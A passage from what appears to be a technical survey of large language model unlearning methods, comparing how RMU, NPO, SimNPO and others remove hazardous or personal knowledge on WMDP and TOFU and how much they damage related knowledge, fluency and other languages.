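Every method that cut target accuracy by more than 25% also cut adjacent accuracy by at least 16%. The table leaves out three methods that did the model almost no harm but also made it forget almost nothing.

Gradient ascent lowered accuracy about as far as possible, since guessing alone gets a quarter of the questions right. RMU removed about 88% of the model's above-chance accuracy on the target and 47% on the adjacent subjects, while NPO removed 53% and 28%. The ratio of target loss to adjacent loss is about the same for both, so the two methods were about equally selective in these runs, though RMU removed more. NPO's ratio might change if it trained for longer. The three adjacent subjects have only 410 questions in total, so small differences mean little.

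Ataee and Triantafillou also measure how much unlearning changes the sensitivity of the model's weights to each kind of text. Across the twelve methods, the gap in this change between target and adjacent text is essentially uncorrelated with the gap in accuracy (r = −0.13).

Results were similar for a second target, knowledge of cyberattacks. In *Beyond Single-Value Metrics*, Lang, Guo and colleagues (2025) tried to remove this knowledge from Llama-3-8B, then tested the model on ordinary computer science, such as data structures and computer organization. GradDiff cut accuracy on attack questions from 62% to 17%. It also cut accuracy on ordinary computer science from 57% to 30%, close to guessing, while MMLU fell only from 62% to 60%. RMU preserved nearly all of the ordinary computer science knowledge, but it also removed little of the attack knowledge, lowering accuracy on those questions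 only to 59%.

### Open-ended answers near the target

The last two columns of the table above show how many times higher perplexity was after unlearning. Perplexity rises as a model assigns less probability to real text. NPO lost less adjacent accuracy than RMU, but its perplexity on harmless texts from the same fields rose by a factor of 10³⁰, compared with about 100 for RMU. An NPO model can still pick the right option in a virology exam while assigning almost no probability to an ordinary paragraph about viruses. Perplexity on Wikitext barely changed for most methods, but Wikitext is also the usual retain set for WMDP, so it is the text on which training most directly preserves the model's behavior.

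Ko, Just and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, looked at what unlearned models write. They had a language model write harmless questions based on keywords from the forget texts, then filtered out any question answerable from those texts. Another language model graded the unlearned models' replies from 1 to 10, where 1 usually means an incomplete or garbled answer.

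For RMU on WMDP's biology texts, this left 105 questions. The average grade fell from 7.8 to 4.5, and 46% of the replies got the lowest grade, up from none. Fluency, which the grader scored separately out of 5, fell from 4.8 to 2.9. Yet scores on the standard tests hardly changed. MMLU went from 58.5% to 57.4%, and MT-Bench, a set of conversation tasks graded out of 10, from 7.3 to 7.0.

Ko and colleagues tested three other methods on a different model and target, harmful replies about subjects such as drugs and weapons. After gradient ascent with a KL retain loss, 75% of adjacent questions received the lowest grade, compared with 39% after LLMU (which adds ordinary retain training and random wrong answers to gradient ascent) and 32% after NPO with a retain loss. These three figures can be compared with one another but not with RMU's.

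They call such failures "knowledge holes" and also searched for holes further from the target. They used reinforcement learning to train a model to write valid questions that the unlearned model answers badly, then kept the questions with the worst replies. For RMU, the replies to 98.7% of the questions found got the lowest grade. Because the search selected questions for failure, this figure is evidence that such questions exist but doesn't measure how often a user would meet one.

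The search found that RMU caused failures mostly on questions about virology, vaccines and diagnostics, whereas the other three methods also caused failures on questions about cooking, folklore and entertainment. When asked how to tell whether a mushroom is edible, a model trained using gradient ascent with a KL loss repeated the word "here". *Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports preliminary evidence of similar knowledge holes in models that also process images.

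The damage can vary widely by chance. When Ko and colleagues repeated LLMU with three random seeds, this time updating all the model's weights, the average adjacent grade fell from 7.3 to 5.2, with a standard deviation of about 2. A comparison based on one run per method could easily rank the methods wrongly.

The failures were also hard to fix. Further training on the failed questions brought LLMU's adjacent grades back above 7, but harmful replies returned on 10% of the forget prompts with ordinary training and 90% with a KL loss. The researchers then tried adding failed questions to the retain set and unlearning again from the original model. New searches kept finding new failures, and over three rounds the share of adjacent questions with the lowest grade went from 39% to 8%, then 65%, then 28%.

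### Repetition and instruction following

Some methods damage a model's replies to requests unrelated to what they were meant to remove. MMLU can miss this damage completely because it only compares the probabilities of a few answer options. Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning That Lasts*, argue that this way of scoring favours models that can no longer write fluently, and they add two tests based on AlpacaEval, a collection of everyday instructions.

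The first test measures repetition. It counts the two-word and three-word sequences in a model's replies and computes the entropy of each distribution:

$$H = -\sum_g p(g)\log p(g)$$

where $p(g)$ is the share of sequences that are $g$. A reply that repeats one word forever contains only one such sequence and has zero entropy, so a low score means heavy repetition. The second test has a language model compare each reply with the original model's reply to the same instruction. Counting a tie as half a win gives

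$$\text{win rate} = \frac{\text{wins} + 0.5 \cdot \text{ties}}{\text{wins} + \text{losses} + \text{ties}}$$

The original model scores 0.5 by definition, and an unlearned model should stay near that. Singh and colleagues removed 100 facts about niche historical topics, such as the Cod Wars, from Llama-3.2-3B. They count a fact as remembered if any of several versions of the question gets the right answer:

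| Method | Facts remembered | MMLU | Repetition score (higher is better) | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 76% | 59.6% | 637 | 0.50 |
| GradDiff | 2% | 57.5% | 442 | 0.22 |
| NPO | 6% | 57.6% | 447 | 0.27 |
| SimNPO | 32% | 57.7% | 101 | 0.10 |
| DPO | 32% | 58.5% | 628 | 0.42 |
| RMU | 12% | 49.6% | 618 | 0.37 |
| JensUn | 0% | 57.7% | 625 | 0.48 |

GradDiff, NPO, SimNPO and JensUn score within 0.2 points of one another on MMLU, but their win rates range from 0.10 to 0.48. RMU has the lowest MMLU score of the six methods but the third-highest win rate. DPO's replies are about as varied as the original model's but lose more of the comparisons, so the repetition score isn't enough by itself.

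JensUn is Singh and colleagues' own method, so others need to confirm its lead. It trains the model to answer "No idea" to forget questions, using a bounded loss that makes small changes to the model at first. This risks making the model also say "No idea" to related questions it should answer. Singh and colleagues checked 4,000 replies to such questions and found refusals or broken text in 4.2%.

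The other methods ranked differently on RWKU, a benchmark about famous people, where Singh and colleagues tested Phi-3 Mini. NPO had a win rate of 0.48 and SimNPO 0.47, while DPO fell to 0.20. But NPO still answered half of the forget questions, compared with 6% in the history experiment, and win rates are only a fair comparison between methods that have forgotten similar amounts.

The retain loss can matter as much as the forget loss. In Lang and colleagues' experiments on Llama-3-8B, NPO with ordinary training on the retain set lowered the MT-Bench score from 5.6 to 5.2. With a KL retain loss, the score fell to 1.0, the lowest possible, even though the model forgot less and still got 56% on MMLU. Gradient ascent lowered the score to 1.0 with the KL loss, but only to 4.0 with ordinary retain training. MT-Bench was almost no use for measuring the effect on Mistral-7B, which scored only 1.7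 before any unlearning.

Unlearning can break a model's answers to questions unrelated to the target topic. In *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a model after using GradDiff to unlearn hazardous biology. When asked when the State of Israel was established, the model output a long string of slashes and asterisks. They also used a language model to grade the readability of answers to MMLU questions. GradDiff scored 0 out of 10 and NPO 1.7, compared with 5.5 for the original model.

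Drops that large are believable, but smaller differences on this scale probably aren't. RMU scored 7.2, well above the model it started from, although unlearning biology shouldn't make a model's answers more readable. On MUSE Books, even gradient ascent scored higher than the original model, 3.1 compared with 2.3.

### Questions that mix forget and retain content

Thaker and colleagues looked at 72 unlearning papers from 2024 and found that 82% test forget questions and retain questions separately. This rewards any method that can tell the two kinds of question apart, whether or not it removes knowledge. To show this, they wrote a filter that does no unlearning and simply refuses whenever a question or reply contains the full name of a forget author. On TOFU's largest forget set, it refused 99.7% of the forget questions and answered every retain question correctly.

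Another test paired questions about two TOFU authors, one from the forget set and one from the retain set. A retrained model invents something about the forget author, Nikolai Abilov, and correctly names the retained one, Adwoa Ampomah. The IdkNLL model, which was trained to refuse, declined to answer either question. ECO, which uses a classifier to detect questions about the forget set and then corrupts the prompt, answered both and so leaked the fact it was supposed to hide. Gradient ascent did about as well on pairs as on single questions, but its answers to single questions were already worse.

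*BLUR* (Hu, Kale and colleagues, 2025) extended the paired test to four benchmarks. It used ROUGE to measure how much of the original model's answer to the retain question remained after unlearning. With NPO on WMDP, the score was 0.19 when the retain question was asked alone and 0.06 when a forget question came first. The other methods also lost about two thirds or more of their score on WMDP. Some of the drop may come from having two questions to answer, but Hu and colleagues don't report how the original model scores on the pairs, so we can't tell how much.

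The evidence from multiple-choice questions is cleaner because it includes that control. Thaker and colleagues replaced one wrong option in each MMLU question with "SARS-CoV-2", a term that appears often in the WMDP forget texts. The right answer was still available, and the original model found the changed questions slightly easier. RMU's accuracy fell by about 28 points, to close to chance. A version of RMU with adversarial training did even worse.

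Methods that act on the model's outputs don't share this weakness. When Hu and colleagues inserted terms from a longer list, RMU's score fell from 61% to 50%, while the scores for gradient ascent and NPO changed by less than a point. A single term from the forget texts is probably enough to make an RMU-trained model scramble its activations.

Real questions may mix the two kinds of knowledge more thoroughly. Hu and colleagues wrote 50 questions comparing Harry Potter with *The Lord of the Rings*, such as how the Elder Wand and the One Ring show the corrupting influence of power, and put them to models that had unlearned only Harry Potter. For all five methods, more than 80% of the replies scored below 3 out of 5 for correct information about *The Lord of the Rings*. It isn't clear what an ideal reply would be, though, since half of each question is about material the model was meant to unlearn.

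### When losing related knowledge is acceptable

Dangerous knowledge also overlaps with harmless knowledge. Hu and colleagues give the example of asking whether Botox is a suitable treatment for migraines, which is an ordinary medical question about botulinum toxin, a potential weapon. WMDP's questions cover knowledge closely related to dangerous knowledge, so a method that succeeds at unlearning them will have removed some things that ordinary virologists use. Thaker and colleagues similarly argue that successful unlearning should lower scores on retain questions that depend on the target knowledge.

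Removing too much knowledge is also easier to remedy than removing too little. A student who gets no answer about viral replication can open a textbook, but nobody can take back advice that helped someone build a weapon. To limit the loss to legitimate users, Li and colleagues suggest that developers release the unlearned model to the public and give approved users access to the original.

This is a good argument for accepting some lost virology, but it doesn't justify every loss of ability. For example, Ko and colleagues found that a model unlearned with RMU replied with a string of broken words when asked how virology relates to medicine and biochemistry. Answering that question would not help an attacker, and even a plain refusal would be more useful than gibberish. The argument is also weaker for computer security, where defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers, and weaker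 still for private facts or copyrighted books.

Even when the target is dangerous, the last bit of forgetting may greatly weaken the model on adjacent questions. Ko and colleagues saved LLMU's model at several points during unlearning. After 600 steps, 4% of its replies to the forget prompts were still harmful, and its average grade on adjacent questions was 7.0, almost as good as before unlearning. By step 740, none of the replies were harmful, but the adjacent grade had fallen to 3.4. A developer worried about biological weapons might reasonably accept that loss, but for most other targets the model from step 600 looks like the better choice.

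## Deleting facts about people: results on TOFU

Maini and colleagues introduced TOFU in 2024 and found that none of the simple methods they tried, such as gradient ascent and GradDiff, unlearned effectively. Newer methods come much closer to the retrained reference model, but studies disagree about which is best.

SimNPO has the most consistent record. It ranks at or near the top of two recent comparisons that its inventors took no part in. NPO and AltPO do well in one and badly in the other. Much of the disagreement depends on whether a model gets a higher score for forgetting more than the retrained model does.

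### A ranking that reverses without privacy

Dorna and colleagues compared eight methods on Llama 3.2 1B. Each method got 27 tuning runs and had to remove facts about 20 of TOFU's 200 invented authors. TOFU normally tests a model on the same questions it trained on, so the researchers reworded the questions.

Dorna and colleagues gave every model three scores between 0 and 1. The forgetting score combines extraction strength, exact memorization, the truth ratio and the probability of a paraphrased answer. They call this score "memorization", although a higher score means the model remembers less. The privacy score measures how closely the results of four membership inference attacks match those for the retrained model. The utility score combines Model Utility with a fluency score. For the fluency score, a classifier checks the model's replies about the forgotten authors for gibberish. The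 last two columns are harmonic means.

| Method | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility | All three | Without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.00 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Retrained reference model | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| UNDIAL | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| AltPO | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.76 |
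| IdkNLL | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.93 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| IdkDPO | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.14 | 0.71 |
| GradDiff | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 | 0.87 |

With privacy counted, SimNPO and RMU lead and GradDiff comes last. Without it, GradDiff comes first and SimNPO falls to sixth.

Dorna and colleagues report 0.58 for the retrained model in both rankings, but that figure includes its privacy score. The harmonic mean of its other two scores, 0.31 and 0.99, is 0.47. In the ranking without privacy, six of the eight methods therefore score higher than the retrained model, which deletion is supposed to imitate.

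This happens because the forgetting score does not penalize over-forgetting. The retrained model still gets part of each answer right, since it can copy the author's name from the question, complete common phrases and sometimes guess the genre. GradDiff's score of 0.97 means it has suppressed most of these correct parts too. The ranking that includes privacy is therefore the better guide for a deletion request.

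That ranking depends almost entirely on privacy, though, because the overall score is a harmonic mean, which one very low score pulls down sharply. NPO, AltPO and IdkDPO each score 0.06 on privacy, so even perfect forgetting and utility would only have brought their overall scores to 0.16. All three also score lower on privacy than the model did before unlearning. Since they forgot more than the retrained model, they have probably overshot it.

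The near tie between SimNPO and RMU is also misleading. SimNPO forgets almost exactly as much as the retrained model and loses no utility. RMU loses a lot of utility and makes up for it in the score by forgetting more than it should. If forgetting beyond the retrained model's 0.31 earned no credit, SimNPO would score 0.52 and RMU 0.44.

The way Dorna and colleagues chose runs probably lowered some methods' privacy scores. For each method, they kept the run with the best combination of forgetting and utility. They left privacy out because a developer who needs to delete data won't normally have a retrained model to compare with. This is realistic, but it favours runs that over-forget. The table therefore shows NPO and AltPO tuned to forget as much as possible, and less aggressive tuning might have given them much better privacy scores.

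Dorna and colleagues published the final version at NeurIPS 2025, and it lists 13 methods instead of nine. The 13 are the methods in the code library, and the earlier version had also included one more method than it ranked. In their conference slides, they still name SimNPO as the best performer, but they call the ranking "highly variable" and say it depends heavily on tuning.

### NPO and AltPO do better in a second comparison

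Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, tested six methods on Llama 3.2 3B, using the same code library and all three of TOFU's forget sets. Two of the methods leave the model's weights alone. SPUL learns a few vectors that it adds to every prompt, and ICUL puts examples in the prompt, including a wrong answer to the forget question. The study is mainly about attack prompts, but it also reports results on plain questions:

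| Method | Forget quality (2 / 10 / 20 authors) | PrivLeak, % (2 / 10 / 20 authors) |
|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 / 0.965 / 0.942 | +29 / +12 / +8 |
| SimNPO | 0.999 / 0.924 / 0.984 | +4 / −8 / −1 |
| AltPO | 0.919 / 0.988 / 0.994 | −5 / −12 / −12 |
| RMU | 0.765 / 0.466 / 0.581 | −30 / −10 / +15 |
| ICUL | 0.405 / 0.088 / 0.006 | −25 / −17 / −17 |
| SPUL | 0.266 / 0.006 / 0.001 | −23 / +14 / +13 |

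SimNPO, NPO and AltPO all have high forget quality on every set. SimNPO also has the PrivLeak closest to zero on every set, and it is the only method to come within the 5% margin used on MUSE on any of them. RMU is less consistent. Its PrivLeak of −30% on the smallest set suggests that it forgot too little, and its +15% on the largest suggests that it forgot too much.

SimNPO does well in both studies, but their results for NPO and AltPO differ. Dorna and colleagues found that these two methods matched the retrained model very poorly, while Gupta and colleagues found a close match. The choice of metric can't explain much of this difference, because PrivLeak also uses a membership inference attack. The models differ in size, which may matter. The most likely cause is the choice of runs. Dorna and colleagues picked runs that forgot a lot, whereas Gupta and colleagues don't report their learning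 rates or how many settings they tried. If Gupta and colleagues used milder settings, NPO and AltPO would have stayed closer to the retrained model.

The studies also disagree about how much RMU harms the model. In the first comparison, its utility was 0.61, the lowest of the eight methods. In the second, by Gupta and colleagues, its Model Utility was about 0.50, level with NPO, SimNPO and AltPO. Unlike the first utility score, Gupta and colleagues' score leaves out the fluency of replies about the forgotten authors. RMU scrambles the model's activations on questions about those authors, so much of its low score in the first comparison may come from garbled replies to them, with little loss of other knowledge. However, Gupta and colleagues don't give the model's utility before unlearning, so their figures can't show how much any method reduced it.

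Two of Gupta's co-authors helped invent AltPO, as did Dorna and Mekala, so the researchers' own interests don't explain SimNPO's lead. Those interests are a reason for more caution about AltPO's lead in forget quality on the two larger sets, which is very small anyway. On 400 questions, the three best methods differ by less than 0.01 in their distance from the retrained model.

### What changes as the forget set grows

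Gupta and colleagues report that the prompt-based methods collapse as the forget set grows. ICUL's forget quality falls from 0.405 to 0.006, and SPUL's from 0.266 to 0.001. But forget quality isn't comparable between sets of different sizes, and converting the scores back into gaps from the retrained model ($D$) gives a different picture. (These gaps come from the full version of the test, because the short formula is inaccurate for high p-values.)

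| Method | 40 questions | 200 questions | 400 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.125 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| RMU | 0.15 | 0.085 | 0.055 |
| ICUL | 0.20 | 0.125 | 0.12 |
| SPUL | 0.225 | 0.17 | 0.14 |

ICUL's gap on 400 questions is about the same as NPO's on 40, yet ICUL's forget quality is 0.006 and NPO's is 0.919. The prompt-based methods' falling gaps don't show that they improved, because chance produces larger gaps in smaller samples, but nothing here suggests that they got worse. The 400-question set has enough questions to show that NPO is closer to the retrained model than ICUL is. The 40-question set is nearly useless for ranking methods, since NPO and RMU are only one question apart on it.

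The same problem affects *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models* (Lizzo and Heck, 2026), which tested seven methods on Llama 3 8B and concluded that unlearning gets harder as the forget set grows. GradDiff's forget quality fell from 0.007 on the smallest set to about 10⁻²⁵ on the largest, but both scores imply a gap of about 0.38. NPO's forget quality fell from 0.79 to 0.03, although its gap shrank from about 0.15 to 0.10.

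The effect on utility is more convincing because it doesn't depend on a p-value:

| Method | 2 authors | 10 authors | 20 authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.61 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| GradDiff | 0.61 | 0.30 | 0.59 |
| NPO | 0.46 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| FLAT | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| UNLEARN | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.60 |

Gradient ascent appears to do little damage when the model forgets two authors, but it destroys the model when it forgets ten. A likely reason is that larger forget sets involve more training. If a method makes the same number of passes through each set, 20 authors require ten times as many updates as two, and gradient ascent has no limit on how far those updates can push the model. FLAT, which trains on the forget data with a different kind of loss, and UNLEARN, the researchers' own method, lose almost nothing. GradDiff's recovery on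 the largest set is odd and may only reflect variation between single runs.

The ranking by forget quality also changes with set size. NPO leads on the two smaller sets, but UNLEARN leads on the largest with 0.26, followed by FLAT with 0.08. The gaps for these three methods on the largest set are all between 0.07 and 0.10, so NPO's drop to third is less dramatic than its score makes it look. Its loss of utility is the stronger reason to avoid it in this experiment.

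Gupta and colleagues had much better results with NPO on the largest set, with a forget quality of 0.94 (0.03 here) and a utility of 0.49 (0.23 here). The models differ, and the two studies may also have used different retain losses for NPO.

### Forgetting in one language and asking in another

A person who asks a company to delete their data presumably wants it gone in every language. Lizzo and Heck translated TOFU into Spanish, Italian, Hindi and Chinese, and also made versions of the Hindi and Chinese in Latin letters. They had a model unlearn the 20-author set in one language and tested it in the others.

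Most of their results concern UNLEARN, which works differently from the methods above. Lizzo and Heck describe three steps. UNLEARN first trains a small set of extra weights on the forget facts, one layer at a time, to find a matrix $T$ that represents them. It then removes the parts of $T$ that overlap with related tasks the model should keep, which leaves $T'$. Finally, it subtracts a mixture of the two from the model's weights $W$:

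$$W' = W - \alpha T' - (1-\alpha)T$$

Raising $\alpha$ toward 1 protects the related tasks more but removes less of what they share with the target.

The forget quality after unlearning in English was:

| Test language | Llama 3 | Mixtral | Aya 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.257 | 0.215 | 0.315 |
| Spanish | 0.197 | 0.177 | 0.248 |
| Italian | 0.249 | 0.201 | 0.263 |
| Hindi, Latin letters | 0.174 | – | 0.149 |
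| Hindi, own script | 0.040 | – | 0.040 |
| Chinese, Latin letters | – | 0.0005 | 0.153 |
| Chinese characters | – | 10⁻¹¹ | 0.046 |

The researchers' pass mark is 0.1. Forgetting carries over to Spanish and Italian on all three models, and fails in Hindi and Chinese script wherever they tested it. The Mixtral results in Chinese mean little, because the model's utility on Chinese characters was only 0.05 before unlearning. (Other tables in the paper give Mixtral's English score as 0.334, which would also pass.)

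Transfer is much weaker in the other direction. After unlearning in Hindi script, Llama 3 passed in Hindi with 0.154 but scored 0.002 in English and less than 0.0001 in Spanish and Italian. Translation errors probably don't explain the failures. Bilingual reviewers approved between 93% and 99% of the 400 examples they checked in each language, with slightly higher approval for Hindi script than for romanized Hindi.

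None of the other methods passed in Spanish after unlearning in English. On Llama 3, FLAT scored 0.084 in English, close to the pass mark, but about 10⁻¹² in Spanish. GradDiff kept a utility of 0.59 in English, but its utility in Spanish fell from 0.59 to 0.05. An English retain set may do little to preserve a model's ability in other languages.

Unlearning in several languages at once usually works better than unlearning in one. When Lizzo and Heck unlearned in every language except Hindi script on Llama 4, the model scored 0.123 in Hindi script, compared with at most 0.085 after unlearning in any single other language. They say this helped for every language they left out, but their table shows that Aya 23 scored higher in Spanish after unlearning in English alone (0.248) than after unlearning in all the other languages (0.165).

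They also split the weights that UNLEARN found into a shared part and a part specific to each language. Removing the shared part made the model pass in every language, whereas removing one language's part mostly affected that language. This suggests a practical way to improve transfer, at least for methods that edit the weights directly.

Gupta and colleagues found far less leakage across languages. They translated the 40 questions about two authors into seven languages and counted a reply as a leak if its ROUGE-L score was above 0.3. Only 33 of 1,116 replies (about 3%) leaked. The rate was 10% in German for all four fine-tuned methods, and zero in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese.

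These findings don't necessarily conflict. A model can have low forget quality, meaning that it differs statistically from the retrained one, without ever stating the fact. The 3% figure also lacks a baseline, because Gupta and colleagues don't report how often the model gave the answers in these languages before unlearning. A small model that learned the facts in English may never have been able to state many of them in Japanese.

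### From invented authors to real people

The model learns TOFU's facts in a short round of fine-tuning just before unlearning begins. Facts about a real person may be spread over many documents, in different words and languages, and mixed with facts about relatives and employers. Lizzo and Heck warn that a model may store facts from pretraining differently from facts added by fine-tuning, so their results may not apply to real personal data.

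TOFU also gives each method the exact text the model learned the facts from. A company answering a real deletion request may find only some of the relevant documents. Without a retrained model for comparison, the company also has no simple way to tell when its model has forgotten enough, so a method that matches the retrained model on TOFU could easily stop too early or too late on real data.

The real case closest to TOFU is a company that has fine-tuned a model on its own customer records and needs to remove one customer. As in TOFU, the company has the exact text, and the model learned the facts late in training. SimNPO would be a reasonable first choice. But exact deletion is also easiest here, because the company can repeat the fine-tuning without that customer's records. Unlearning becomes worthwhile mainly when requests arrive too often to repeat the fine-tuning each time. For facts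 from pretraining, where retraining is rarely practical, TOFU is more useful for ruling methods out. A method that badly damages the model while removing 20 invented authors probably won't do better on a real person whose details are scattered across the training data.

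## Removing hazardous knowledge: results on WMDP

WMDP has no retrained model to compare against, so researchers look for low accuracy on the hazardous questions and an otherwise unchanged model. RMU came close to this when Li and colleagues introduced it alongside the benchmark in 2024. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (Tang and Khanna, 2026) reports that, in the version of Zephyr-7B that Li and colleagues released, accuracy on the cybersecurity questions fell from 44.0% to 28.2%, close to chance, while MMLU fell by only one point.

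In later comparisons, RMU usually does better overall than methods that make unwanted outputs less likely, such as NPO, mainly because the model can still write and follow instructions afterwards. There is much less evidence that RMU is more selective. Every method that removes most of the hazardous biology knowledge also removes a lot of closely related harmless knowledge. RMU's reported loss on MMLU also ranges from one point to 37, depending on who ran it.

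### Twelve methods on one model

Fan and colleagues ran twelve methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with biology texts as the forget set and Wikitext as the retain set. Each run lasted 125 steps, with four texts per step. They tuned the learning rate, the weight on the retain loss and, for some methods, one other setting. The refusal methods need questions to refuse, so GPT-4o turned the biology texts into question-answer pairs for them. As a result, these methods trained on a format closer to the test than the others did.

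The researchers tested each model with multiple-choice questions and with questions that required written answers, which they graded using the entailment score. Each prompt included two sample answers so that the model wouldn't fail just by using the wrong format. To measure how much unlearning harmed other abilities, they used three multiple-choice tests (MMLU, MathQA and TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions) and two written ones. The written tests were GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and IFEval, which checks whether a model follows instructions such as a word limit.

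| Method | How it works | Entailment score | Score with GPT-4o-mini as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | – | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| GradDiff | Pushes outputs away | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| NPO | Pushes outputs away | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| SimNPO, NPO+SAM, NPO+IRM | Pushes outputs away | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| RMU | Disturbs representations | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| RR | Disturbs representations | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| RMU+LAT | Disturbs representations | 0.21 | 0.17 |
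| TAR | Disturbs representations | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| IDK+AP | Trains refusals | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| DPO | Trains refusals | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| ELM | Trains refusals | 0.38 | 0.31 |

Lower scores mean less of the hazardous knowledge appears in the replies. The methods rank in almost the same order under both judges, and the 95% intervals are no wider than ±0.03. Those intervals account only for the choice of questions, and retraining with a different random seed might change the scores by more.

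NPO and RMU score almost the same on multiple-choice questions, at 28% and 27%. On written answers, NPO's entailment score is much lower than RMU's (0.02 against 0.16), partly because some of NPO's output is gibberish. Gibberish can never contain the right answer, so it gets the same score as perfect forgetting.

Fan and colleagues looked at the raw scores that each model gives to possible next tokens. NPO had pushed the scores of A, B, C and D down to similar low values, far below those of tokens that belong to garbled text, more or less ruling them out as answers. RMU left the scores closer to the original model's but changed which of the four letters scored highest. On one question, both models switched from the right letter to the same wrong one. Both methods also broke replies about the target when the models had to write the answer, though RMU did so less badly. The NPO model repeated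 a single string, while the RMU model produced ordinary English words that meant nothing.

The two methods differ more clearly on tests of general ability. NPO scored 46% on MMLU and RMU scored 60%. (The researchers describe the two as comparable on multiple-choice utility, which is hard to reconcile with a 14-point gap.) On a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B, the MMLU scores were closer, at 72% for NPO and 76% for RMU. But on GSM8K, where the model has to write out a solution, NPO scored 0% and RMU 90%, and on IFEval they scored 14% and 45%. NPO's apparent lead in forgetting also nearly disappeared on the larger model, with entailment scores of 0.28 for NPO and 0.34 for RMU.

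The researchers ranked the twelve methods on forgetting and utility, measuring each with both multiple-choice questions and written answers, and averaged the four ranks. RMU came first overall, SimNPO was the best of the methods that push outputs away, and DPO was the best of the refusal methods.

An average rank is a crude measure because it ignores the size of the gaps between methods. A rise in entailment from 0.00 to 0.02 lowers a method by at least as many places as a rise from 0.24 to 0.38. The average also favors garbled replies on one of the four measures. Both problems worsen RMU's average rank, and it ranks only eighth on entailment, so its first place overall is more convincing. The researchers' own interests cannot explain the result either, since two of them helped invent SimNPO.

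However, the tuning may have put SimNPO at a disadvantage, because the search only covered values of $\beta$ from 0.01 to 0.1. Even at 0.1, a text whose tokens have a typical probability of 0.01 still gets a factor of about 0.77, so the push hardly weakens as the model forgets. At these settings SimNPO behaves much like GradDiff, which may explain some of the damage it did.

### Methods that teach refusals

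DPO, the method that the TOFU studies call IdkDPO, kept GSM8K and IFEval close to the original model's level. Its weakness is incomplete forgetting, since the right answer still follows from about a third as many replies as before. ELM left even more, over half. IDK+AP removed much more than either but finished last in the overall ranking because it cost so much utility. (Fan and colleagues write that DPO forgets best of the three in written answers, but their own table gives that place to IDK+AP.)

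They suspected that IDK+AP damages the model because it trains heavily on fixed refusals, whereas DPO only has to make a refusal more likely relative to the old answer. To test this, they trained with DPO for a few epochs and then switched to IDK+AP. The model kept more of its utility and still forgot the target. This result covers only one pair of methods, but the change is easy to make for anyone who wants a model that refuses.

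Most other methods don't produce clear refusals. Liao and colleagues had a language model grade replies to WMDP's biology questions from 0 to 10 for how clearly they refuse. NPO and GradDiff scored 0, RMU scored 2.9, and the researchers' own method, TRU, scored 6.6. TRU trains the model on refusals that come with written reasons, alongside a GradDiff loss. On MMLU questions, though, the grader gave TRU's answers only 2.6 for being specific, compared with 6.4 for RMU's. DeepSeek's reasoning model both wrote the refusals that TRU trains on and graded the results, which may favour TRU.

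### Harmless questions close to the target

MMLU contains few questions close to the hazardous knowledge being removed, as the earlier virology results showed. Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2027), in *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, therefore extended WMDP with harmless "boundary" questions to create WMDP++. They asked GPT-5.2 to sort WMDP's biology and cybersecurity questions into 25 topics per field, then to write four safe questions per topic that match the originals in technical depth and style. This gave 100 new questions for each field.

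They tested five methods on Llama-3-8B and Zephyr-7B. Four are familiar, and the fifth, OrthoGrad, removes from each forgetting update the part that would interfere with retain examples. In the tables below, "target" is accuracy on WMDP's own questions. The biology results were:

| Method | Llama: target | Llama: MMLU | Llama: boundary | Zephyr: target | Zephyr: MMLU | Zephyr: boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
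| Before unlearning | 0.69 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.98 |
| RMU | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| ELM | 0.33 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.27 | 0.53 | 0.28 |
| NPO | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| SimNPO | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| OrthoGrad | 0.27 | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.36 |

And for cybersecurity:

| Method | Llama: target | Llama: MMLU | Llama: boundary | Zephyr: target | Zephyr: MMLU | Zephyr: boundary |
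|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.96 |
| RMU | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| ELM | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 0.35 |
| NPO | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| SimNPO | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.62 |
| OrthoGrad | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.30 |

Zephyr's results after RMU show most clearly how much damage MMLU can fail to detect. The model's score fell by one point on MMLU and by 51 points on the boundary biology questions. Even on MMLU's high-school and college biology questions, it fell only from 72% to 69%.

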